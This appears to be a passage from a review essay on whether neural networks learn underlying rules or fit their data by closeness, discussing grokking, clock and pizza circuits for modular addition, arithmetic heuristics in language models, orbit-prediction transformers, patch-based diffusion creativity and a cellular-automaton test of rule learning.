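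The models matched people less well within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Shani and colleagues measured how close each word's representation was to that of its category name, and for most models this closeness had a correlation below 0.2 with human typicality ratings. They then scored the models' groups and the human categories by adding the information needed to tell items apart to the average squared distance of items from the centre of their group. The models' groups always scored better. The researchers concluded that language models compress aggressively, while people accept less efficient categories to preserve meaning.

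The scoring favours the models, though. K-means, the method that formed the models' groups, reduces the squared distance between items and the centre of their group, and that distance makes up half of the score. People did not form their categories to suit a language model's representations. The result is good evidence that the two sets of categories differ, but weak evidence that people compress less well.

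Research on colour words points the other way. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025) applies the information bottleneck to a speaker who names a colour and a listener who tries to work out which one the speaker means. A language with more colour words can be more precise but takes more information to use. By this measure, human languages come close to the best possible trade-off. The researchers asked 39 models to name 330 standard colours in English. Many used a simpler system than English speakers do, though Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to the English one.

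Imel and Zaslavsky tested whether the models were merely copying their training text by giving them invented colour words assigned at random. Each model was given a few examples and named all 330 colours, and some of its answers became the examples for the next round. Over many rounds, the initially random naming systems became more efficient and more like human ones, as they had when people did a similar task. Only Gemini 2.0 produced the full range of efficient systems found among people, while the other models settled on very simple ones.

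People can look inefficient in one study and nearly optimal in the other because each study measures how well categories preserve something different. The colour study uses a model of human colour perception to measure how well a listener can recover the colour a speaker had in mind. Shani and colleagues measured closeness within each model's own representations because they had no such outside standard. A learner's categories will resemble ours only if it has reason to preserve the distinctions that matter to us, and we cannot tell whether it does from the length of its description.

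## Do networks do arithmetic by a rule, by heuristics or from memory?

A table of sums and a procedure for computing them can give the same answers, so researchers have to look inside a network to tell which it has learned. Arithmetic suits this work because the correct rule is simple and an experimenter can hold back as many problems as needed for testing. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic often memorise their training problems first and find a general procedure much later. Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text and are harder to analyse. Two studies of some of the same language models reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

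### Grokking

Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) give a recent example in *Are UFOs Real?*, from the baseline runs for a study of a regulariser that shortens the delay. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97. Dividing x by y modulo 97 means finding the number z for which z × y leaves the remainder x when divided by 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is one more than 97. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such problems, since y cannot be 0. They trained the network on half of these problems and tested it on the other half.

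In one typical run, the network got at least 99 per cent of the training problems right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out half stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps, then climbed quickly and passed 99 per cent after about 79,000. Stopping the run at 10,000 steps would have suggested that the network could only memorise.

With weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the median time to generalise was 98,000 steps over eight runs with different random seeds. Without it, all eight networks still generalised, but the median rose to 1,255,000 steps.

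The network's internal activity changes gradually, even though its accuracy rises suddenly. Sheppard and colleagues recorded how individual hidden units responded to every pair of numbers. Regular patterns were faintly visible well before the accuracy rose, and they sharpened as training went on.

### Adding on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows how small transformers trained on modular addition compute their answers. The networks receive each number as a separate symbol, but they learn to place the numbers around a circle and add by rotating around it.

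The procedure is easiest to follow for a small modulus. To add 3 and 5 modulo 7, place each number a at the angle 2πa/7 and record the cosine and sine of that angle. These are −0.90 and 0.43 for 3, and −0.22 and −0.97 for 5. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The result is 0.62 and 0.78, which is the position of both 8 and 1, because they are a full turn apart on the circle. The procedure therefore needs no separate step for taking the remainder. The network then scores each possible answer c with cos(2π(8 − c)/7) and gives the answer with the highest score.

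With a single circle, the correct answer scores 1, but its two neighbours still score 0.62. A second circle, on which each number's angle is twice as large, gives its highest wrong scores to different numbers, so adding the two circles' scores gives the correct answer a much larger lead.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
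| Score at frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Extra frequencies matter more modulo 113, because at frequency 1 the neighbours of the correct answer would score 0.998. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues' transformers used between three and eight frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric steps in an image generator that received the numbers as pictures rather than symbols and produced a picture of the answer.

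### How researchers tested the circular procedure

Waves in a network's activity could be a side effect that plays no part in its answers. To test this, Nanda and colleagues used ablation, removing part of the activity and observing how the answers changed. Any pattern of activity across the 113 numbers is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and according to the circular account, only a few specific frequencies matter. Removing those should ruin the network's answers, while removing the others should do little harm. Nanda and colleagues concluded that their ablations confirmed the account. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, point out that nobody had isolated one step in the account, the multiplication of cosines and sines, inside the network.

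Nanda and colleagues also tracked the circular procedure during training and divided grokking into three phases. The network first memorises the training answers. The circular procedure then forms while the memorised answers remain. In the last phase, called cleanup, the memorised answers disappear. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that accuracy on new pairs rises only during cleanup because, until then, the memorised part adds noise that drowns out the procedure's correct answers.

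*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops the usual explanation for why the general procedure replaces memorisation, which is that the procedure is more efficient. Memorising takes additional weight for every training pair, whereas the circular procedure uses the same weights for all of them, so it can give equally confident answers with smaller weights overall. Once the network fits its training data, the loss is close to zero and changes the weights very little, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. The network can then keep its training answers correct with smaller weights by shifting from the memorised answers to the procedure.

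Efficiency under weight decay cannot be the whole explanation. Sheppard and colleagues' networks also generalised without weight decay, and their paper cites work in which networks grokked while their weights were growing. Some of Song and Ye's transformers learned modular division without first memorising the training answers.

These experiments support the structure-learning account more directly than tests of a network's answers can. At the start of training, the symbols for 112 and 0 are no more alike than any other two, so a network can't solve new pairs by their closeness to pairs it was trained on until it has learned which numbers are close. After that, interpolating around the circle amounts to following the rule, but only for the numbers from 0 to 112, because the network has no symbols for others.

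### Clock and pizza

The circular procedure became known as the clock. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues found that some transformers use a different procedure they named the pizza. It averages the positions of the two numbers instead of multiplying their cosines and sines.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the midpoint between the two positions lies in the direction of 4, which is half of 8. For 2 + 6, which also makes 8, the shorter way round the circle passes through 0, so the midpoint lies in the direction of 0.5, opposite 4. All pairs with the same sum modulo 7 have midpoints on one straight line through the centre. Doubling the angle gives the answer from either side of the centre, since twice 4 is 8, twice 0.5 is 1, and 8 and 1 are the same position on the circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite later work showing that the network's hidden layer does the doubling by approximating an integral.

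The midpoints lie at different distances from the centre. On a circle of radius 1, the distance is 0.62 for 3 + 5 but only 0.22 for 2 + 6. At any one frequency, a pizza network's signal is therefore weaker for some pairs than for others with the same sum, while a clock network's signal depends only on the sum. Researchers can use this difference to tell the two apart even if both answer every pair correctly.

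*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that clock and pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The modulus 113 is prime, so addition modulo 113 can't be split exactly into smaller problems like this. But each frequency sorts the numbers into rough groups, and combining a few of these groupings leaves one clear candidate.

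This would partly unify earlier findings that the number of frequencies depends on the type of network and that training settings can change the circuit. However, whether two networks use the same algorithm then depends on how detailed the description is. The clock and pizza algorithms combine two numbers differently, but both use several frequencies to narrow down the answer. In an even less detailed description, every network that adds correctly counts as using the same algorithm.

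### Helix-shaped numbers in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for a similar procedure in three language models with six to eight billion parameters. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0 per cent.

They proposed that these models represent a number a by its position on a line and on four circles, which takes nine values:

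a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. For 37, the circle with period 10 encodes the last digit, 7, and the circle with period 2 encodes that the number is odd. The line and the circle with period 100 give the number's approximate size.

Their main test was activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activity during one problem with activity from another. Suppose the model is working on 12 + 5, and the researchers replace its activity for 12 with the helix's version of 37. If the helix contains what the model uses to add, the score for 42 should go up. In GPT-J, patching in the helix raised the score of the intended answer by 7.21 at the best layer, about 86 per cent of the 8.34 produced by patching in the model's real activity. Patching in the nine directions in which the activity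 varied most, with no assumed shape, raised the score by 6.13, and patching in a polynomial fit raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect.

They then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for the two numbers to the end of the problem. Layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark regard this as a form of the clock. They also approximated the inputs of about 4,600 important neurons, 1 per cent of the total, with waves of the same four periods. Patching in these approximations gave roughly 75 per cent of the performance that the real inputs gave.

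The method could only test a shape that the researchers had chosen in advance. The helix did worse than directions fitted without assuming a shape on whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so number representations probably contain other structure. More importantly, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 combine two helices into a third, so a large collection of narrow rules that gave the same outputs for the same inputs could have passed their tests.

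### Many narrow heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reported that language models do arithmetic with a large collection of narrow rules. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They used activation patching to find the attention heads and layers that affected the answers most. In Llama-3-8B, these parts alone accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough.

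They classified 91 per cent of these important neurons by the problems that activate each one most. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest.

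Removing all the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, and reduced accuracy on other problems by less. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Removing them had the same effect in every earlier version of the model tested, back to training step 23,000. The heuristics accumulated gradually, and at least after that step there was no sign of a switch from one mechanism to another like the one in grokking.

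Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a table of memorised answers. These models could easily store such a table, since the answers to Kantamneni and Tegmark's 10,000 sums take about 76,000 bits and GPT-J has six billion parameters. The evidence against memorisation is that the important neurons each respond to a broad class of problems. If the models had stored the answers, we would expect neurons that respond to particular sums.

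The 96 per cent figure describes the parts of the model that matter and does not measure how much the heuristics explain. The researchers drew up the categories after looking at the neurons, and counted a neuron as a match if the problems it responded to most strongly overlapped enough with those in a category. Sorting neurons one at a time also cannot reveal a procedure that depends on how they work together. Suppose ten neurons each respond to sums with a different last digit. Classified separately, they are ten heuristics. But if each one pushes the model's activity in a different direction around a circle, together they represent the last digit as an angle, like the hand of a clock.

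### How the heuristics fit together

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found an arrangement of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 in the ordinary way to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. It does not rotate around a circle, as the modular-addition networks do, even though earlier work had shown that language models represent the months on one.

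Activation patching works in both directions between ordinary sums and questions about months. Activity from 6 + 8 can make the model answer a question about months with "February", and activity from the question about August can make it complete an ordinary sum with 14. Patching from months to sums gave the predicted sum more than 60 per cent of the time, counting cases in which the model added an extra 100, and never gave the name of a month. When the model got a question about months wrong, patching often showed that it had worked out the correct sum but failed to convert it to a month. The model represented the months as a circle where it read the month, but the circle was not detectable at the place and layer where the addition happened, so a model can have a geometric representation that seems suited to a calculation without using it for that calculation.

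Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons there. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the other neurons in that layer instead reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One neuron in the period-5 group, for example, responds to questions about clock time in which the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. By itself, this neuron looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, but each neuron in the group also pushes the activity in a particular direction on the period-5 circle, and the combined push points to the sum's remainder modulo 5.

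The two findings are compatible for the addition of small numbers in this model, because the heuristics describe when individual neurons respond and the helix describes what groups of neurons produce. Finding narrow neurons therefore does not rule out an algorithm, although Nikankin and colleagues' title suggests that it does. Feucht and colleagues' evidence is good but limited to one model and one layer. To change the model's answer by setting positions on the circles, they had to make the signal ten times as strong as normal, which may mean that later layers also use other information. Nikankin and colleagues' account also covers multiplication and division, for which nobody has shown that the neurons combine in a similarly orderly way.

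Models also seem to use the same neurons when a problem is written in different ways. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The most important neurons overlapped across the formats. For problems that the 8-billion-parameter model solved in one format but not in another, they then copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt to the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of the failed multiplications. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

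Naganna and colleagues infer that the failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit. But they copied the activity from late layers, at the position where the model is about to answer, so the copy may already have contained the finished answer. The experiment shows that these neurons control the answer in every format, but it is weaker evidence of where the failed attempts went wrong. The shared neurons also don't always behave the same way in each format. For addition, 54 per cent of them fell into exactly the same categories of heuristic in all three formats, and the average for the four operations was 31 per cent.

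### Where the periods of 2, 5 and 10 come from

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every language model they examined, and in simple word vectors that predate modern language models. The same waves appear in a count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A wave in a model's representations may therefore reflect only these frequencies.

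Fu and colleagues then tested whether the waves carried usable information. They trained linear probes, simple readouts of a network's activity, to identify each number's remainder, and scored them from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect. Probes on a transformer with 300 million parameters scored 85 for remainders modulo 10. Probes on an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored no better than chance, although the LSTM was trained on the same text and had a stronger period-10 wave. In the LSTM, each group of numbers with the same last digit had a distinct average position, but the groups were so spread out that they overlapped.

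Several things determined whether the information became usable:

- **Data.** When the researchers replaced each sequence's numbers with those from another sequence, the transformer's score for modulo 10 fell from 85 to 29. When they drew every number at random with its usual frequency, the score fell to chance. The waves hardly changed in either case.
- **Architecture.** The LSTM learned usable groups once the researchers added connections that let information skip layers.
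- **Optimiser.** The transformer scored 85 with one standard training method and 72 with another.
- **Tokeniser.** This is the component that splits text into the units a model reads. Networks trained only on addition learned the groups almost perfectly if long numbers were split into blocks of three digits. If every number was a single unit, their scores stayed near chance.

The tokeniser has this effect because each three-digit block of a long sum is a sum modulo 1,000, plus any carry. Long addition therefore contains modular addition, even though nobody set it as a task. The periods also depend on the base in which numbers are written. Networks trained on addition in base 15 learned groups for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10.

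These results weaken any argument that relies only on finding waves in a model's activity. They weaken the helix account less, because Kantamneni and Tegmark also changed the activity and observed the effect on the answers. Both sides of the larger dispute can cite these results. The representations come from regularities in text and notation, as the direct-fit account would predict, but the same regularities can lead a network to learn variables that are useful for calculation.

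### Longer sums and other models

Circles may be less important in some other models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma4-12B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. They found 22 directions in its activity that largely control the answer, so swapping activity along them between two problems usually swaps the answers. The 11 that best matched circular waves recovered only 23 per cent of the effect, compared with 84 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. The clock may therefore depend partly on a tokeniser that treats a whole number as one unit, as the tokenisers in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study do for small numbers.

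Someone who can add two numbers can add a third by repeating the procedure. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found that the older model GPT-NeoX-20B did well with two numbers but solved at most 12 per cent of three-number problems that mixed addition and subtraction. In 62 per cent of the problems, they detected at most one of the three numbers at the place where the model produces its answer. The model could not simply reapply whatever procedure it had learned for two numbers.

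Long sums also require carrying. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model represents a carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. Together they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds column, so the carry is 1. If the quantity is 0.98, a small error can push it past 1 and make the next digit one too high.

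The model's frequent off-by-one errors fit this proposal, since they cluster where the quantity is close to a whole number. Plots of the model's final layer also show activity changing smoothly as the quantity grows. Most of this evidence is correlational, although Wen and colleagues corrected many errors by comparing separate readouts of the column total and the carry. If they are right, the model approximates carrying much as a smooth surface approximates addition modulo 113, with mistakes where the correct answer suddenly jumps.

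## Do networks learn the laws behind their data, and can they go beyond it?

If Wen and colleagues are right about carrying, a language model can get most long sums right with only an approximation to the rule. Astronomers could also predict the planets' positions before anyone knew the law behind their motion, and Freeborn uses this history to illustrate degrees of understanding. Tycho Brahe could predict the planets' next positions by interpolating from his accurate records of where they had been. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from a geometrical rule, that each orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. A network that predicts orbits accurately could be using any of these three methods.

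### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The task was to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones, given at regular intervals. On solar systems outside the training data, the predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, and 1 is a perfect score.

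In Newtonian mechanics, the future of an orbit depends only on its present state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network works with states, it should readily learn any other quantity that depends on them. The researchers' inductive bias probe tests this as follows:

1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a weighted sum of the state variables.
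2. Train the network further on 100 examples of this quantity, which researchers call fine-tuning.
3. Record the fine-tuned network's predictions for a fixed set of new orbits.
4. Return to the original network and repeat these steps with new invented quantities, 100 times in all.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of orbits. Orbits in similar states should get similar predictions each time, and orbits in different states should usually get different ones.
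6. Do the same with a simple learner that receives the true states, to find out how similar the predictions ought to be.

The probe measures which orbits the network makes similar predictions for. It does not score individual predictions as right or wrong, because 100 examples allow many reasonable guesses. The orbit network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and its predictions often differed for orbits in nearly the same state.

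Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force, which according to Newton is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of other solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), neither of which makes physical sense. When a learner received the true states, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

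In the solar-system test, the learner with the true states was a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts the force from the two training cases with the most similar states. It got the forces right, so prediction by closeness, the basic operation of the direct-fit account, was enough in suitable coordinates. The transformer seems to have lacked those coordinates. Its five formulas are also consistent with Freeborn's view that networks capture regularities in fragments, each of which works over a limited range.

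A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network could hardly have learned that mass from the positions, and the force test may seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this objection with a version in which two bodies of similar mass orbit each other and fine-tuning included two known forces from every orbit. The program again found a wrong formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

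They obtained similar results with the board game Othello. They trained networks on the moves of 20 million games, after which at least about 90 per cent of the networks' top-ranked moves were legal. For the probe, they gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned the networks on a few examples. A network that keeps track of the board should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different ones apart. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, so learning to predict moves had not helped.

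The networks tended to group positions that allow the same legal moves. A network fine-tuned to reconstruct the whole board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. It was first trained to predict moves, which doesn't always require knowing the whole board.

### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a separate symbol. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more alike to the network than bins on opposite sides of the solar system, so it had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

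It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to predict each bin's position from the trained network's representation of it, they got an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters of points. A network with such a poor map cannot easily work out the distance between two bodies, which it needs to calculate the force.

More data would help, but finer bins need more of it. In experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error of the map followed

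1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33/D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training positions. By this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

They therefore gave a new network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then built up as the network predicted each position from its own earlier predictions, until planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to cope with such errors. With the best noise level, it predicted orbits more accurately than the best network with bins, whatever the amount of data.

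The network's representations depended on how many past positions it could use. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the measurements of the ellipse and for the force on the planet.

| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With a long record, the network represented the orbit much as Kepler did. With two positions, it represented the force, for a reason that comes from Newton's equations. Over a short interval Δt,

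next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Without any force, the planet would repeat its last step. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Repeating the step would take it to (1.020, 0.199). If the acceleration is 1 towards the sun and Δt is 0.2, the last term moves it by 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), back on the circle. With so little information, computing the acceleration is the most direct way to predict the next position.

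These results refine Vafa and colleagues' finding more than they refute it. The failure depended on the form of the input and the length of the record, so it does not reveal a fixed limit of transformers. But even after Liu and colleagues repaired the map, accurate prediction alone did not lead to the force law. They had to restrict the network to two positions, which they knew was the number Newton's equations need. The restriction also made its long-range predictions worse, because Kepler's method fits many points and is less sensitive to noise, so training for accuracy would favour that method.

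The two teams also tested different things. A linear probe shows that information about the force is present in the network, whereas the inductive bias probe tests whether the network relies on the state when it learns something new. Liu and colleagues did not apply the inductive bias probe to their networks. Their task was also simpler, because every orbit had a sun of the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the sun's mass varied tenfold, so two positions would not be enough to determine the acceleration.

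A network trained on densely sampled positions could learn to map position to acceleration accurately without learning a formula that works outside the range of its data. The orbits in Liu and colleagues' data stayed between 0.1 and 3.6 units from the sun. They speculate that a network that had learned the force law would work in cases very unlike its training data. A simple test would be to check whether the two-position network's predictions remain accurate for a planet 10 units from the sun.

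### New images from old patches

Image generators make pictures unlike any of their training images. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) offers an explanation that accurately predicts individual pictures and does not depend on the generators having learned general rules about how things look.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a picture by starting with pure noise and removing it in small steps. With a finite training set, the best strategy at each step is to estimate how likely each training image is to lie behind the noise, then move towards the average of the training images weighted by those probabilities. As the picture gets closer to one training image, that image gets more weight, so the process always ends in a copy. A diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly could therefore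 never produce a new image.

Kamb and Ganguli suggest that two limits of convolutional networks, a common design for images, prevent this. At any one step, each pixel depends only on a small patch around it, and the network treats patches the same way wherever they are in the image. With these limits, the best strategy is to compare the patch around each pixel with every patch of the same size in the training images. The pixel then moves towards a weighted average of the centres of those patches. Apart from a rescaling of the training images, the weight of training patch i is

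wᵢ ∝ exp(−dᵢ²/2σ²)

where dᵢ is its distance from the current patch and σ² is the amount of noise left. Suppose two training patches have squared distances of 2 and 4. When σ² is 1, the closer patch counts 2.7 times as much as the other. When σ² has fallen to 0.1, it counts about 22,000 times as much, so the pixel settles on a single training patch. Pixels far apart can settle on patches from different images.

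If the training set is one all-black image and one all-white image, and patches are 3 × 3 pixels, the theory allows any picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch. A picture with a black left half and a white right half qualifies, because a black pixel next to the dividing line has six black pixels and three white ones in its patch. A single black dot on white doesn't qualify, because the other eight pixels in its patch are white. The number of allowed pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image.

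The theory needs no training. It computes a specific picture from a given sample of noise, using the training images and the patch size at each step. Kamb and Ganguli measured the patch sizes in trained networks, then compared the theory's pictures with the ones that trained networks made from the same noise. The typical r² was between about 0.9 and 0.96 for digits, clothing, small photographs and faces.

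The theory also predicts mistakes. In the last steps the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can develop into a trouser leg without any information about how many legs already exist. The trained networks produced trousers with three legs, and the theory often predicted the same extra leg from the same noise.

The explanation is less complete for more powerful models. Many generators also have attention layers, which connect distant parts of the image. For one such model, the typical agreement fell to 0.77, still above the 0.48 for a theory of pure copying. The model often seemed to turn the patchwork into a coherent object, and the theory does not explain how.

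Researchers also disagree about why networks depend on small patches. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that Lukoianov and colleagues trace this dependence to the data. Even the best linear method for removing noise uses mainly nearby pixels in natural photographs, but distant ones in aligned faces. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) argues that neither the data nor the patch size is a sufficient explanation, because changing other details of a convolutional network can make it produce copies or blurred images. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the patch theory to images made of discrete symbols, and predicts that the theory will hold less well with small datasets, large patches or many different symbols.

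This is some of the best evidence for the direct-fit account of convolutional generators, since a formula based on closeness to stored patches predicts individual outputs. It also shows that a network can produce new images without any rule for the whole image. We would expect errors like the three-legged trousers from a system that is consistent only over short distances.

### Why almost every new case counts as extrapolation

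The images Kamb and Ganguli generated can be far from every training image even though each small part is close to a training patch. Whether this counts as extrapolation depends on the definition. Under Balestriero and colleagues' convex-hull definition, almost every new case in high dimensions is extrapolation, for reasons that have little to do with its difficulty.

A point lies inside the hull only if it is a weighted average of training points. Suppose the points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions. A ball with nine-tenths of the radius has only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent, of the volume, so almost every new point is more than 0.9 from the centre. Two random directions in 100 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a typical training point is only about 0.1 from the centre when measured along the line from the centre through the new point. Even among a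 million training points, there is almost certainly none beyond 0.6 in that direction. No average of numbers below 0.6 can be more than 0.9, so the new point is outside the hull.

The new point came from the same source as the training points, and nothing about it is unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concludes that, for data that really vary in many dimensions, all generalisation requires extrapolation in this sense. An ordinary new photograph of a cat then counts as extrapolation, and so does a photograph of an animal that appears nowhere in the training data, so the word no longer separates easy cases from hard ones.

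Freeborn thinks both sides of the earlier dispute are probably right, because most predictions are extrapolation by the hull definition but close to interpolation on the lower-dimensional manifold where the data lie. Freeborn also thinks networks probably do badly beyond that manifold. In an experiment Freeborn describes, Gary Marcus trained a network to repeat the number it received, using only even numbers. The network correctly repeated other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones.

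Marcus regarded the odd numbers as outside the training set, but on the number line 7 lies between 6 and 8, so it is inside the hull of the even numbers. As with Powell and colleagues' waves, binary input changes this result. The last binary digit of every even number is 0, and no average of zeros gives 1, so in binary 7 is outside the hull.

Researchers can avoid the problem by withholding from training a case for which closeness gives the wrong answer. A network that gets such a case right must have used something else in the data.

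### Rules with a missing case

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, built a test of this kind from cellular automata. In Rule 150, a cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of three cells (itself and one on each side) are 1, and 0 otherwise. The rule has eight cases, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray trained small transformers to predict how a row of 101 cells changes, but the training loss excluded every position where one chosen pattern occurred.

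If the withheld pattern is 111, the correct next value is 1. The other patterns give misleading evidence.

| Number of cells that differ from 111 | Patterns | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| One | 110, 101, 011 | 0 |
| Two | 100, 010, 001 | 1 |
| Three | 000 | 0 |

All three of the closest patterns have the value 0, as do four of the seven patterns. Whichever pattern is missing, its three closest patterns and most of the seven have the opposite value, because changing any one cell changes the answer. Gray proved that many methods based on similarity between inputs, including nearest neighbours and common kernel machines, can never favour the correct answer here.

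The training data still contained indirect evidence about the missing case. The transformer predicted four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next. A wrong value for the withheld pattern therefore led to wrong values in neighbouring cells a step later, and many of those cells did count in the loss. Gray confirmed with a separate calculation that one step is not enough to determine the missing value, but two are.

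The table below shows how the transformers did on Rule 150 and on Rule D, a more complex rule that uses two cells on each side and so has 32 patterns.

| Experiment | Patterns withheld | Successful runs | Mean accuracy on withheld patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 150, 50 passes over the data | 1 of 8 | 8 of 80 | 10.6% |
| Rule 150, 220 passes, patterns that failed at first | 1 of 8 | 47 of 60 | 71.5% |
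| Rule D, four steps | 8 of 32 | 10 of 10 | 96.7% |
| Rule D, one step | 8 of 32 | 0 of 10 | 63.1% |

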